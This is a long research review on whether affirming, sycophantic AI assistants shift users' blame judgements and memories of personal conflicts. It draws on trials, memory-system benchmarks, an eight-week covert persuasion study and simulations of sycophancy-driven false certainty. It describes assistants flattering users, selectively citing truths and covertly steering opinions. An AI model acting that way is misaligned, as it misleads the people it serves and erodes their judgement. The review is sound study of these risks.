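After an affirming chat, Becky could feel more in the right on Tuesday night and no longer feel that way by Friday. Cheng and colleagues' experiment would have missed such a change, because it ended on the day of the chat. After 40 weeks, Kim's and Jim's lawyers still leaned toward the side they had argued, but no study of AI assistants appears to have followed people for nearly that long. Several have followed people for two weeks to about a month, but in most of them the assistant argued with people or helped them reinterpret something rather than simply agreeing with them.

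### Three weeks with an affirming assistant

The best evidence on repeated agreement is the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, with 1,364 adults in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, all versions of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had twelve conversations, four a week, each lasting at least seven turns. For each conversation, they chose one of 16 situations in which someone was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these situations because in such cases uncritical agreement could do real harm.

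People with the affirming assistant felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. The affirming assistant's advice focused more on the user and less on other people than the advice from the other two assistants did.

The table compares the affirming group with the neutral group on broader measures. A positive figure means a higher score in the affirming group.

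| Measure | Standardised difference | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaning toward the AI over friends and family for advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

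The two significant differences are small. People in the affirming group averaged 5.51 out of 7 for satisfaction with their social contact, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had registered this measure in advance, but only as exploratory. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether affirmation made people less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant.

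Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggest that people began to judge their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the affirming group the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

Certainty is the measure closest to Becky's case. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over twelve conversations, when it should have risen if each round of agreement made them a little surer of themselves. The affirming group was never detectably more certain than the neutral one. But participants chose a new subject each time, so the trial didn't test the effect of discussing one grievance repeatedly. Someone who complains about Lorna twelve times might become surer about Lorna but not about other subjects.

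The trial also ended when the conversations did, so it can't show which of the effects it found would have remained a month after people stopped using an assistant. It did not measure blame or memory. The team's separate test of blame found no effect, but it covered a single conversation.

Another of their experiments suggests that an affirming chat could have lasting effects indirectly. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral assistant, then to imagine talking about it with someone close to them. Those who had the affirming chat felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (a standardised effect of 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (0.18). Becky might then not bother to ring Gareth, or to raise the matter with Lorna, the only other person who knows about the apology. This is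 a guess about what people would do, though, and in the three-week trial the affirming group spent as much time with others as the neutral group.

People may also keep choosing the assistant that agrees with them. When 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to go on talking to the affirming one.

### Weeks after a single conversation

In three other studies, researchers contacted people again well after their conversation had ended. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring judgements of blame. In that study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and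 four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if the rating was below it.

Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later, a standardised effect of about 1. The chatbot argued for strictness with only 26 people, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The average rating of acts discussed with the other chatbot barely changed.

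According to the paper's abstract, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings wasn't statistically significant in either direction. The data show that the change lasted, but not whether it grew.

A more basic worry is that both changes ran toward the middle of the scale, as extreme ratings tend to do whenever people rate something twice. The average stayed steady for acts discussed with the other chatbot, but this isn't very reassuring, because those acts presumably included both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even so, when they combined both directions in one index and compared the two chatbots, the effect at two weeks was 0.41 and only just significant (p = 0.043).

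Participants also said how severely the person in each scenario should be punished. The chatbot shifted those answers slightly at first, but the overall effect was gone two weeks later. Apparently a person can keep thinking an act was less wrong without changing their mind about how severely it should be punished.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change how readily people accept that they may be wrong. The chatbot taught about 200 of the 400 participants what intellectual humility is and asked them about situations where it would help, including some they made up. The others had an equally long conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards, the first group's humility score had risen 0.19 points more than the second group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same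 14 days later. The standardised effect was 0.46 at first and 0.41 at follow-up.

The study's weakness is that people rated their own humility after a lesson in why humility is good, so some may have learned how a humble person would answer. Mahjabin and Baten didn't test whether participants became fairer in a real disagreement. Their result is consistent with the three-week trial, in which twelve conversations with an affirming assistant didn't change participants' humility. A chatbot designed to make people question themselves seems able to do so for at least two weeks, while one that agrees with them doesn't noticeably make them less humble.

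The longest of the three follow-ups concerns feelings after a breakup. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), 254 adults in the United States and Britain filled in surveys, and about half also talked once, for around 20 minutes, with a chatbot called overit. Its designers thought that agreeing with upset people could keep them upset, so they instructed it to identify a belief behind the person's distress, such as "I'm not good enough", examine the evidence for it and suggest other explanations.

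A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among the chatbot users who replied and by 3.7 points in the comparison group, a standardised effect of 0.70. After about 36 days, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the effect had shrunk to 0.26. The gap narrowed because the comparison group continued to recover, while the chatbot users maintained their improvement.

The comparison group talked to nobody, so the benefit may have come from telling the story or from a sympathetic reply rather than from questioning beliefs. A third of the participants didn't answer the survey at seven days. Menzel and colleagues added the one-month survey as an exploratory measure and sent it only to people who had completed everything on the first day. The relationships had also ended nearly a year and a half earlier on average.

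Menzel and colleagues' study is the only one of the three designed with a theory about memory in mind. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling an emotional memory makes it open to change for a few hours, so reinterpreting it during that time could alter the memory itself. But Menzel and colleagues measured distress, and they accept that people may simply have come to see an unchanged memory differently.

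Challenging a person's belief can lead them to blame the other person more. After a chatbot questioned one participant's belief, they realised that they were "carrying the blame for my failed relationship" when someone they trusted had failed them. An assistant that challenges Becky's belief that she is a bad flatmate could likewise leave her blaming Lorna more. To make her think about Lorna's side, it would have to challenge a different belief.

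None of these chatbots took the user's side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closest to measuring the lasting effects of one that did. Researchers instructed an AI to strengthen people's own views on subjects such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the AI could raise it.

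That fits the pattern from Cologne, where bad news about a listener changed people's recall and good news seemed to add little. Politics is still a poor model for a quarrel, because people have usually heard the arguments for their own political views many times, and another conversation may add little. Becky, by contrast, has known about the bin bag for only a few hours, and nobody has yet told her whether it was fair.

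### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these studies, people talked about what the researchers asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and randomly divided 3,160 of its existing users into two groups. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. In the other group, it behaved normally. At the end, some people in the second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

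Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

The gap arose mainly because basic income rarely came up. Although the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of the people with the persuasive assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the assistant had no effect on them, its effect on the rest was still only about 0.06. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

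This is a reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of people who use assistants. It applies less to quarrels, because a user like Becky brings up Lorna without being steered. Agreement is also unlikely to seem suspicious, so it doesn't have to be disguised. How often Becky wants to talk about the quarrel would limit the effect.

The figure of 0.36 also doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because Velez and colleagues measured it as soon as the conversation ended. They did follow up on a smaller experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10. If the effect on opinions about a quarrel faded at the same rate, a modest initial effect would be very hard to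 detect after two months without a large sample.

### When the assistant stores the story

In the three-week trial, the researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now all keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems typically save short statements about the user and add them to the text the model receives at the start of a new chat.

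Suppose Becky's assistant saves a note that her flatmate leaves dirty pans for months and changes the subject when anyone complains. A month later, Becky asks for help with a message to Lorna about the electricity bill. The model receives the note with her request and suggests being firm because Lorna tends to deflect. Becky hasn't mentioned Tuesday, but the advice is based on her own account of it. It might remind her of the details she told the assistant but not the ones she left out, and she might think the assistant has formed its own view of Lorna.

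No one has tested whether this would affect Becky's memory, but several teams have tested the earlier step, whether stored notes make a model more likely to side with the user. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief or a dubious moral rule. The researchers then asked a model related questions and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the one the user's view favoured.

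GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of the moral questions when it received the whole earlier conversation, and on 41.2% when it received only the notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had made from it. With notes from two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions, which are less like a quarrel than moral questions are, the rate stayed below 4% with all three systems.

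The notes seem to do this because they keep what the user said and lose the reply. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had earlier supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides had said also cut the rate, from 41.0% to 12.8%.

An assistant could therefore question Becky about the bin bag on Tuesday and take her side a month later, because the note contains her complaint but not the assistant's question. If she had answered that the bag was a bit much, the note would probably include her answer.

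Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. They gave 18 models sets of stored notes and asked questions that called for an objective answer. The user's beliefs distorted the median model's answers on about 97% of the questions, and those of the best model, GPT-5.2, on 59%. These figures aren't estimates for ordinary use, because the team searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a question as a failure if even one of three answers was bad. Giving the models only the most relevant notes cut the average rate from 88% to 14%, but the models then nearly always lacked the notes they needed for questions where personal information would have helped.

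Stored notes can also go out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of storing and retrieving past conversations. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of a set of factual questions correctly without stored information, and between 56% and 63% with it. When it had stored information, it more often gave the answer that the user's past remarks pointed to. In another test, where the user's preferences had changed, the model relied on the old preference 16% of the time when given the full conversations and 41% of the time with the memory system Mem0. If Becky and Lorna made up, an assistant might go on advising Becky as if they hadn't.

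All three teams measured the model's answers to invented users. None of them showed those answers to people who had been in a quarrel or tested what such people remembered. A complete record might help Becky, since she could reread what she had typed on Tuesday night and find details she had since forgotten. But it wouldn't contain the text message or the apology if she had told the assistant the same story she told Gareth.

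## What the cases share and what they predict for assistants

No experiment appears to have followed someone like Becky from a quarrel, through a chat with an assistant, to a memory test weeks later, so predictions about her have to combine experiments that each cover part of that sequence. The table lists the main ones. "Same session" means the researchers asked their questions soon after the conversation and did not follow up later.

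| Case | Who told what | What the listener did | Real conflict? | Measures | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing Michael, 1978 | Students described a stranger | Had a known opinion of him, gave no reply | No | Memory | 2 weeks |
| News of the listener's guess, 2005 | Students described a stranger | Recognised him or failed to | No | Memory | Same session |
| Two listeners, 2022 | Students described a stranger twice | One recognised him, the other didn't | No | Memory | 1 week |
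| Roommate letters, 2000 | Students complained about or recommended a roommate | Nothing | No | Memory and judgement | 20 minutes |
| Kim and Jim, 1999 | Students argued one side of a couple's quarrel | Nothing | No | Memory and blame | 40 weeks |
| Students' own quarrels, 1999 | Students wrote as their own lawyer or as a reporter | Nothing | Yes | Feelings only | 8 weeks |
| Confidants, 2020 | People told someone close about an adversary | Took the teller's side | In some studies | Judgement only | Same session |
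| Lineup, 2003 | Witnesses picked out a culprit | Called the choice right or wrong, or said nothing | No | Memory of own certainty and view | 2 days |
| Confirmed guesses, 2001 | Witnesses invented details under pressure | Confirmed some, stayed neutral on others | No | Memory | 1 to 2 months |
| Robbery chatbot, 2024 | Witnesses answered misleading questions | Confirmed false details and added to them, or moved on | No | Memory | 1 week |
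| Own conflicts, March 2026 | Adults described a conflict to an assistant | Took their side or criticised them | Yes | Judgement only | Same session |
| Blame test, 2026 | Adults discussed a conflict with an assistant | Took their side or stayed neutral | Yes | Judgement only | Same session |

The researchers who studied real conflicts measured judgements or feelings. Those who measured memory used an essay, a story or a film, so they could check people's recall against the original. No experiment has combined the two, so any claim that an assistant changes how people remember their own quarrels has to draw on both sets of results.

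Combining memory and judgement is risky, because one changed without the other in the two cases where researchers measured both. Students who complained about a roommate showed a slight slant in memory but gave no harsher ratings. After two weeks, Kim's and Jim's lawyers showed a shift in judgement but no slant in memory.

The table also suggests that agreement has more effect than silence or a neutral reply when whoever agrees seems to know the answer already. It did when a lineup officer told witnesses they had picked the right man, when an interviewer confirmed an invented detail and, less certainly, when a police chatbot confirmed a false one. Agreement had no detectable effect on blame when an assistant knew only what the user had typed. One null result is weak support for a general rule, and the witnesses were probably also less sure of their answers than people are about their own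 quarrels. But the pattern makes sense if people treat agreement as evidence, because agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with information of their own.

### Who adapts to whom

In audience tuning, the speaker adapts to an opinion the listener already holds. An affirming assistant has no opinion of Lorna until Becky types hers, so the assistant adapts to Becky instead. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), a philosophical paper on how chatbots can sustain false beliefs, gives the example of asking Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the inheritance as real and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. Osler argues that people can also get a chatbot to confirm that they were "the rational one in a family argument" by telling it only part of the story.

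The reversal limits what we can predict from the older results. If the listener's opinion comes from the speaker, there is no outside opinion for the speaker's memory to move towards. An assistant could make Becky's memory more one-sided, but we can't estimate how much from the gap in recall that researchers found in Cologne.

Someone who confides only in an assistant that always adapts to them also never has to tell the story in a way that suits a less sympathetic listener. Becky would probably have told a milder story to a friend of Lorna's, and might have mentioned the apology. The students who described James to both an admirer and a critic had to produce a kind version and a harsh one. The idea that telling only one version affects memory is an inference from the tuning experiments, and nobody has shown that it does.

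Two other processes could carry over, because neither depends on who adapts to whom. Becky rehearses the details about the pans and leaves out the apology whether she is writing to Gareth, an assistant or a housing office. Agreement could also act as social verification for an opinion she already holds, as it did when a partner's agreement brought people's views of job applicants into line with their choices. Some tuning might return during the chat, because a first reply that takes her side gives Becky an opinion of Lorna to match, and she may pick harsher details for her next message.

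Real assistants don't simply reflect a user's views, though. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in Britain, about three quarters of whom spent around ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend, it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, compared with people who had talked to nobody. An assistant that takes a user's side in a quarrel may likewise influence them through its own habits, such as recommending a calm conversation.

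### Whether an assistant can share a reality

Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine set four conditions for a shared reality, which can help us judge whether a person could share one with an assistant. The assistant easily meets one condition, since it and Becky are discussing something in particular. Becky would also have to believe that the assistant has an inner state matching hers and feel connected to the assistant through that match, and the match would have to come from suitable motives.

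An assistant wouldn't need real opinions for a user to feel that they share a reality, because that feeling can rest on a mistake. Osler argues that many users experience chatbots as "quasi-Others", addressing them as "you" while knowing that they aren't people. Someone who hears a ringing noise might ask a partner whether they hear it too, to rule out tinnitus. In Osler's view, a chatbot can seem to provide this kind of check on a user's account of events, even though it works from that account.

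Some work supports this. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) found in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* that people felt more affiliation with a language model that imitated their own traits, although they knew it was artificial. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* reports that people credited a chatbot with more capacity for emotion when it responded warmly. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that a conversation can be genuine even if one side has no subjective experience, as long as each side takes up what the other has said and they develop a subject together.

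Other findings suggest that something is missing when the partner is an assistant. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a communication game with another person or with GPT-5. Instructing GPT-5 to describe things briefly and by analogy, as people do, made play with it more accurate, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. But players still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey. The ChatGPT users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) liked its humanlike conversation but kept a mental distance from it. The third condition makes an assistant's motives important, and users have a reason to doubt those motives if they think it agrees because its makers trained it to please.

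Epistemic authority may also matter. The review *Why we believe chatbots* argues that people take fluency and responsiveness as signs of competence. But seeming competent may not be enough to affect memory. In an experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues, students' memories followed a temp's view of an employee but did not follow a board member's view.

An assistant can probably give people some of the feeling of a shared reality, but it is much less certain that this feeling would shape their memory, as it seemed to in Cologne. When Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as human or AI, the label affected people's trust but had no detectable effect on how far the reply swayed them. That is hard to explain if influence depends on trusting a partner. An assistant may be able to change Becky's verdict simply by giving her arguments.

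### How much one agreement is worth

If people treat agreement as evidence, Bayes' rule tells us how much it should change their minds. Suppose Becky thinks there is a 60% chance that she was in the right, and that the assistant agrees with 90% of people who are right and 40% of people who are wrong. Out of 100 people in her position, 60 would be right, and the assistant would agree with 54 of them. The other 40 would be wrong, and it would agree with 16 of them. So 54 of the 70 people who hear agreement are right, and Becky should raise her estimate to 77%.

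The same calculation is quicker in odds. Becky starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and agreement multiplies this by 90/40, or 2.25. If she asks three times and treats the answers as independent, she multiplies by 2.25 each time and reaches 94%. That would be a mistake if the assistant is judging the same story each time and would have agreed again regardless, because she learns nothing new from the second and third answers and should stay at 77%.

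If the assistant agrees equally often with people who are right and people who are wrong, the multiplier is 1, and Becky should stay at 60% however warm or well argued the reply is.

Under her original assumptions, disagreement would be far more informative than agreement. The assistant disagrees with only 10% of people who are right but 60% of people who are wrong, so one disagreement should lower her confidence that she is right from 60% to 20%. Bad news also seemed to matter more than good news in Cologne.

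Audits of real models give a rough upper limit on how confident a model's agreement should make someone. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Even if such a model sided with everybody who was in the right, its agreement should raise Becky's confidence that she was in the right to no more than 75%. For the small models that sided with 75% of the posters judged to be in the wrong, the limit is 67%. These figures assume the forum's verdicts are correct, which they may not be.

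They also assume that the assistant's reply depends on what happened in the flat, when it depends on what Becky typed. If she would have left out the text message and the apology whether or not she was in the right, the assistant would receive the same story in both cases, so its answer couldn't help her work out whether she was in the right. Even a perfectly impartial assistant could tell her whether most people would accept the behaviour in her story, but not whether the story was fair.

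### Two models of repeated agreement

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths work out what happens when a person treats an agreeable chatbot's replies as new evidence. The person has seen some data, d₀, and believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). They choose one hypothesis, h\*, and tell it to the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot replies with an example, d₁, drawn from what the world would be like if h\* were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw its example from the world as it is.

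Because the chatbot's examples follow the person's own expectations, they leave the average belief unchanged: E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀). But each person grows more confident. If 100 people each give themselves a 60% chance of having been right, about 60 will end up convinced that they were right and about 40 that they were wrong, whatever really happened.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, which suggests numbers that go up by two. The real rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did so twice more after seeing new examples from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

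When the chatbot gave random examples of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. When it ran the game without instructions about which examples to choose, only 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were similar when it had instructions to choose examples that fitted each guess (8.4% and a rise of 9.5 points). Flattery doesn't seem to have been the problem, since 11.8% of people found the rule when the chatbot had instructions to praise them but none about examples.

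The random group's large fall in confidence shows that better evidence can leave people less sure, even when more of them are right. In that group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose examples fitted their guesses, so the 56.8-point figure may be somewhat off.

In the number game, the chatbot had the rule and could choose which true examples to show. An assistant discussing Tuesday has only Becky's account of the evening, so it has no other facts to choose from. It can still choose interpretations and general observations, such as that people often bring up money when they feel cornered. If Becky treats such an observation as evidence about Lorna, she is in much the same position as the people who saw only 8, 10, 12.

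In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a longer exchange. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false belief. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one of the two, with a probability that matches their current confidence in it. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of information, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. Sometimes it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. At other times it makes whichever claim, true or false, best supports what the user just said.

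The team ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This rarely happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and to half of the users when all of them were. Although the chatbot had no aim of persuading anyone, small early leanings grew because each reply supported the user's last statement, which made the user more likely to repeat it.

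Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and letting them estimate how much, also helped. These informed users were most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, since they quickly spotted one that agreed nearly all the time. Even with both remedies, some users still became certain of false claims. Selective truths misled informed users more than fabrications did because they were harder to detect.

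This is a simulation of ideal reasoners, and it shows only that the spiral is possible. The evidence from real people is less alarming. In the three-week trial, certainty didn't rise over twelve conversations with an affirming assistant, though each conversation was about a new subject and both models concern a single belief. Frantzi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was sycophantic, people felt more in agreement with it and found it more persuasive, but sycophancy wasn't associated with any change of opinion. This doesn't fit well with a theory in which people count agreement as evidence. But the test was weak, because the researchers hadn't assigned sycophancy at random, and 98% of the conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned position counted as sycophantic.

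### Predictions that could fail

The cases and models lead to several predictions about people who tell an assistant their side of a real quarrel. Unless otherwise noted, an effect means a difference between people whose assistant affirms them and people whose assistant stays neutral.

An affirming assistant should shift how people assign blame more than which details they remember. The main support comes from the two-week results on Kim and Jim. The prediction also fits the assistant's position, since it can endorse Becky's verdict but knows only the facts about Tuesday that she supplied. The roommate letters are evidence against the prediction because they showed the opposite result. The prediction would fail if people with the affirming assistant remembered clearly fewer of the facts that counted against them than the comparison group did, but assigned blame in almost the same way. If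 the groups differed on neither measure, the simplest conclusion would be that affirmation adds nothing to the effect of telling the story.

That prediction doesn't cover an assistant that introduces its own details. Chatbots can change what people remember this way, as in the news-article experiment Hedrih describes. If memory changes over time as it did for Kim's and Jim's lawyers, a difference in details might appear late and then vanish, while the difference in blame remains.

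Affirmation should have more effect when the assistant seems objective. In the worked example, Becky moves from 60% to 77% if she thinks the assistant's agreement depends on who was right, but stays at 60% if she thinks it agrees with everyone. Cheng and colleagues' ratings fit this prediction but show only a correlation. Perceived objectivity added 0.72 to the effect on perceived rightness and −0.52 to the effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The prediction would fail if an experiment made one assistant seem much more objective than another and affirmation from both had the same effect. The experiment with warning labels was too weak a test to settle this.

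When people expect support, criticism should move their judgements further from the neutral group's than affirmation does. This prediction is based on the Cologne case and on the calculation in which Becky lost 40 points from disagreement and gained 17 from agreement. Equal shifts in both directions would count against the prediction. When people expect to hear that they were wrong, agreement should have the larger effect.

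Rereading a full record of the quarrel should correct people's memory of the facts more than it changes whom they blame. Students who reread all of Kim and Jim's story still favoured the person they had defended. For Becky, the record would have to include Lorna's text message. If rereading closed the gap in blame as completely as it corrected the factual errors, this prediction would be wrong, and forgotten facts would seem to matter much more than the Kim and Jim experiments suggest.

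Finally, people who type out their side of a conflict and get no reply should show part of the effect seen in people who tell it to an affirming assistant, when both groups are compared with people who write a balanced account. The roommate letters and the lawyers' stories both had effects without any listener. But in Frantzi and colleagues' study, people who recorded their views on feminism and got no reply gave almost the same opinions afterwards (a correlation of 0.94), and those with strong views didn't become noticeably more extreme. However, they spoke only briefly, many had probably already made up their minds about the subject, and they answered again straight away. The prediction would be wrong if people who got no reply matched those who wrote a balanced account, because telling one side would then have had no effect by itself. It would also be wrong if they shifted as far as people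 with the affirming assistant, because the assistant's agreement would then have added nothing.

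## How to measure a changed memory of a conflict

Several of these predictions compare a change in blame with a change in memory, and researchers can't score a memory without knowing what happened. To test them, researchers need to record the conflict before the chat, give people different listeners, and keep asking what they remember until most of the details have faded.

### Finding out what really happened

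Recording a conflict gives researchers the fullest account to compare later memories with. In *Do Adolescents and Parents Reconstruct Memories about Their Conflict*, Dykas, Woodhouse and colleagues (2010) filmed 189 adolescents discussing things they often disagreed about, such as chores and homework, with each parent for ten minutes. The adolescents and parents rated each discussion straight afterwards and again six weeks later, and coders who knew nothing else about the families rated the films. Adolescents classed as securely attached, based on an interview, later remembered the discussions more favourably than they had first rated them, while insecure adolescents remembered them less favourably. The films allowed the team to check whether these later memories had moved towards what the coders saw or away from it.

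Those ratings covered how positive, negative or hostile a discussion had been, not what each person had said. To test evidence memory, researchers can score what people recall against a transcript, as Brown-Schmidt and colleagues did with 60 five-minute conversations. They split each transcript into "idea units", the smallest pieces with their own meaning, which gave about 221 per conversation. After watching a 20-minute video, participants wrote down all they could remember of the conversation, and coders gave credit for the gist. Two coders agreed 94% of the time on whether someone had recalled a unit. They found it harder to tell an accurate memory from the participant's own commentary.

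People recalled 30% of what they had said and 23% of what their partner had said to them, but only about 4% of what they wrote was wrong. If people remember quarrels similarly, most of the slant will be in what they leave out, and false memories may be too rare to study without a recognition test.

People may argue less heatedly when they are filmed, though. Semeniuk and Riesch (2011), in *Analysis of Participant Reactivity in Dyads Performing a Videotaped Conflict-Management Task*, interviewed five mothers and their children who had argued on camera in a longer study. Four of the pairs found it natural or said it became so over six sessions, but one child said the discussion "didn't get heated like it would if it wasn't being videotaped". Semeniuk and Riesch recommend a practice session, or leaving out the first few minutes if there is only one session. Even with practice, people may still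 hold back on camera, and Becky probably would not have fetched a bin bag.

Disagreement doesn't seem to change how much people remember. Humphreys (2003) had 144 pairs hold five-minute conversations in which they either agreed or disagreed, and found no significant difference in how much they recalled afterwards. This result doesn't show whether disagreement changed whose side their memories favoured.

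Saved messages avoid the camera problem, because people write them without expecting a memory test. Kumar, Hangal and Rosen (2019), in *Autobiographical recall of personally familiar names and temporal information in e-mails*, used a program to pick sentences from e-mails that 44 people had sent over the previous year. Participants tried to name the recipient and the month. They forgot more names as time passed and tended to think e-mails were more recent than they were. Researchers can also use group chats. *Longitudinal study of conversational remembering in WhatsApp group messages* examined the messages of 26 friends in Buenos Aires around the 2020 lockdown.

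A quarrel conducted entirely by text would leave a nearly complete record. Becky's was only partly by text, so her phone holds the message about the double shifts but no record of the bin bag, the insult or the apology. Participants can also reread old messages, which would refresh the memory being tested, so researchers should ask at each follow-up whether they have done so.

A diary entry made the same day can cover things that nobody recorded. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) describes notes written promptly as the most accurate account available when there is no recording or transcript. But writing them affects memory. In *MEMCONS*, the experiment behind that article, one person in each pair wrote a memo shortly after a conversation. A week later, the note-takers recalled more details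 than their partners, though no more accurately. A diary would therefore make every group rehearse the event, including the people who were not supposed to retell it.

Diaries also record how someone saw an event, and that view may already be one-sided. In *Trust and Biased Memory of Transgressions in Romantic Relationships*, Luchies, Wieselquist and colleagues asked people in dating couples every two weeks to report anything hurtful their partner had done, and later asked them to recall those reports. People who trusted their partner more remembered the offences as less serious, even when the researchers controlled for the original reports. This method can detect a change in a person's account, but not whether the first account was fair. If Becky had left the apology out of her diary on Tuesday, researchers could not treat its absence from her account a month later as a change in her memory.

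The remaining source is Lorna, who could supply the apology and the text message, but people in the offender's role distort a story about as much as those in the victim's. Researchers also can't dismiss a detail because only one person mentions it. In the note-taking experiment, both partners recalled just 4.7% of the details a week later. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) conclude that people may recall fewer than 20% of the ideas in a conversation after a short delay, but that a detail someone recalls freely is reasonably likely to be accurate. If Lorna mentions an apology and Becky doesn't, Lorna most likely apologised.

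The main study would probably work best with recorded disagreements between people who live together. Pairs of flatmates or partners could discuss a real, current dispute over a video call, and one of them, chosen at random, would join the experiment that evening. The other would give a separate account but wouldn't talk to an assistant, so that each household had only one experimental conversation. A smaller study of quarrels conducted by text could then check whether the results hold when people argue off camera.

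### Five groups and what each comparison shows

The researchers would randomly assign participants to tell their side to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, to write it down and get no reply, or not to retell it. Everyone who tells the story should write a first account before seeing any reply, so that the assistant's opinion can't affect it.

| Comparison | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
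| Writing with no reply against no retelling | The effect of telling one's side |
| Neutral assistant against writing with no reply | The effect of having a listener who responds |
| Affirming against neutral assistant | The effect of agreement |
| Challenging against neutral assistant | The effect of disagreement |

The table omits the comparison between affirming and challenging assistants because that comparison can't show which assistant caused a difference. The dispute over the 2026 experiments illustrates this problem.

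People also write more to an assistant than on a blank page. If the neutral group typed eight messages and the no-reply group typed one, any difference in their memories could come from the extra rehearsal. The no-reply group should write in eight instalments, with an automatic prompt to continue after each. Coders could then count how many events each participant mentioned that favoured them and how many counted against them. The groups still wouldn't be identical, but the counts would show whether they had rehearsed different material.

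Researchers would need a sixth group that wrote a balanced account to test whether telling one side matters more than telling the story at all. They could omit this group if money were short, because the main question is how agreement affects memory.

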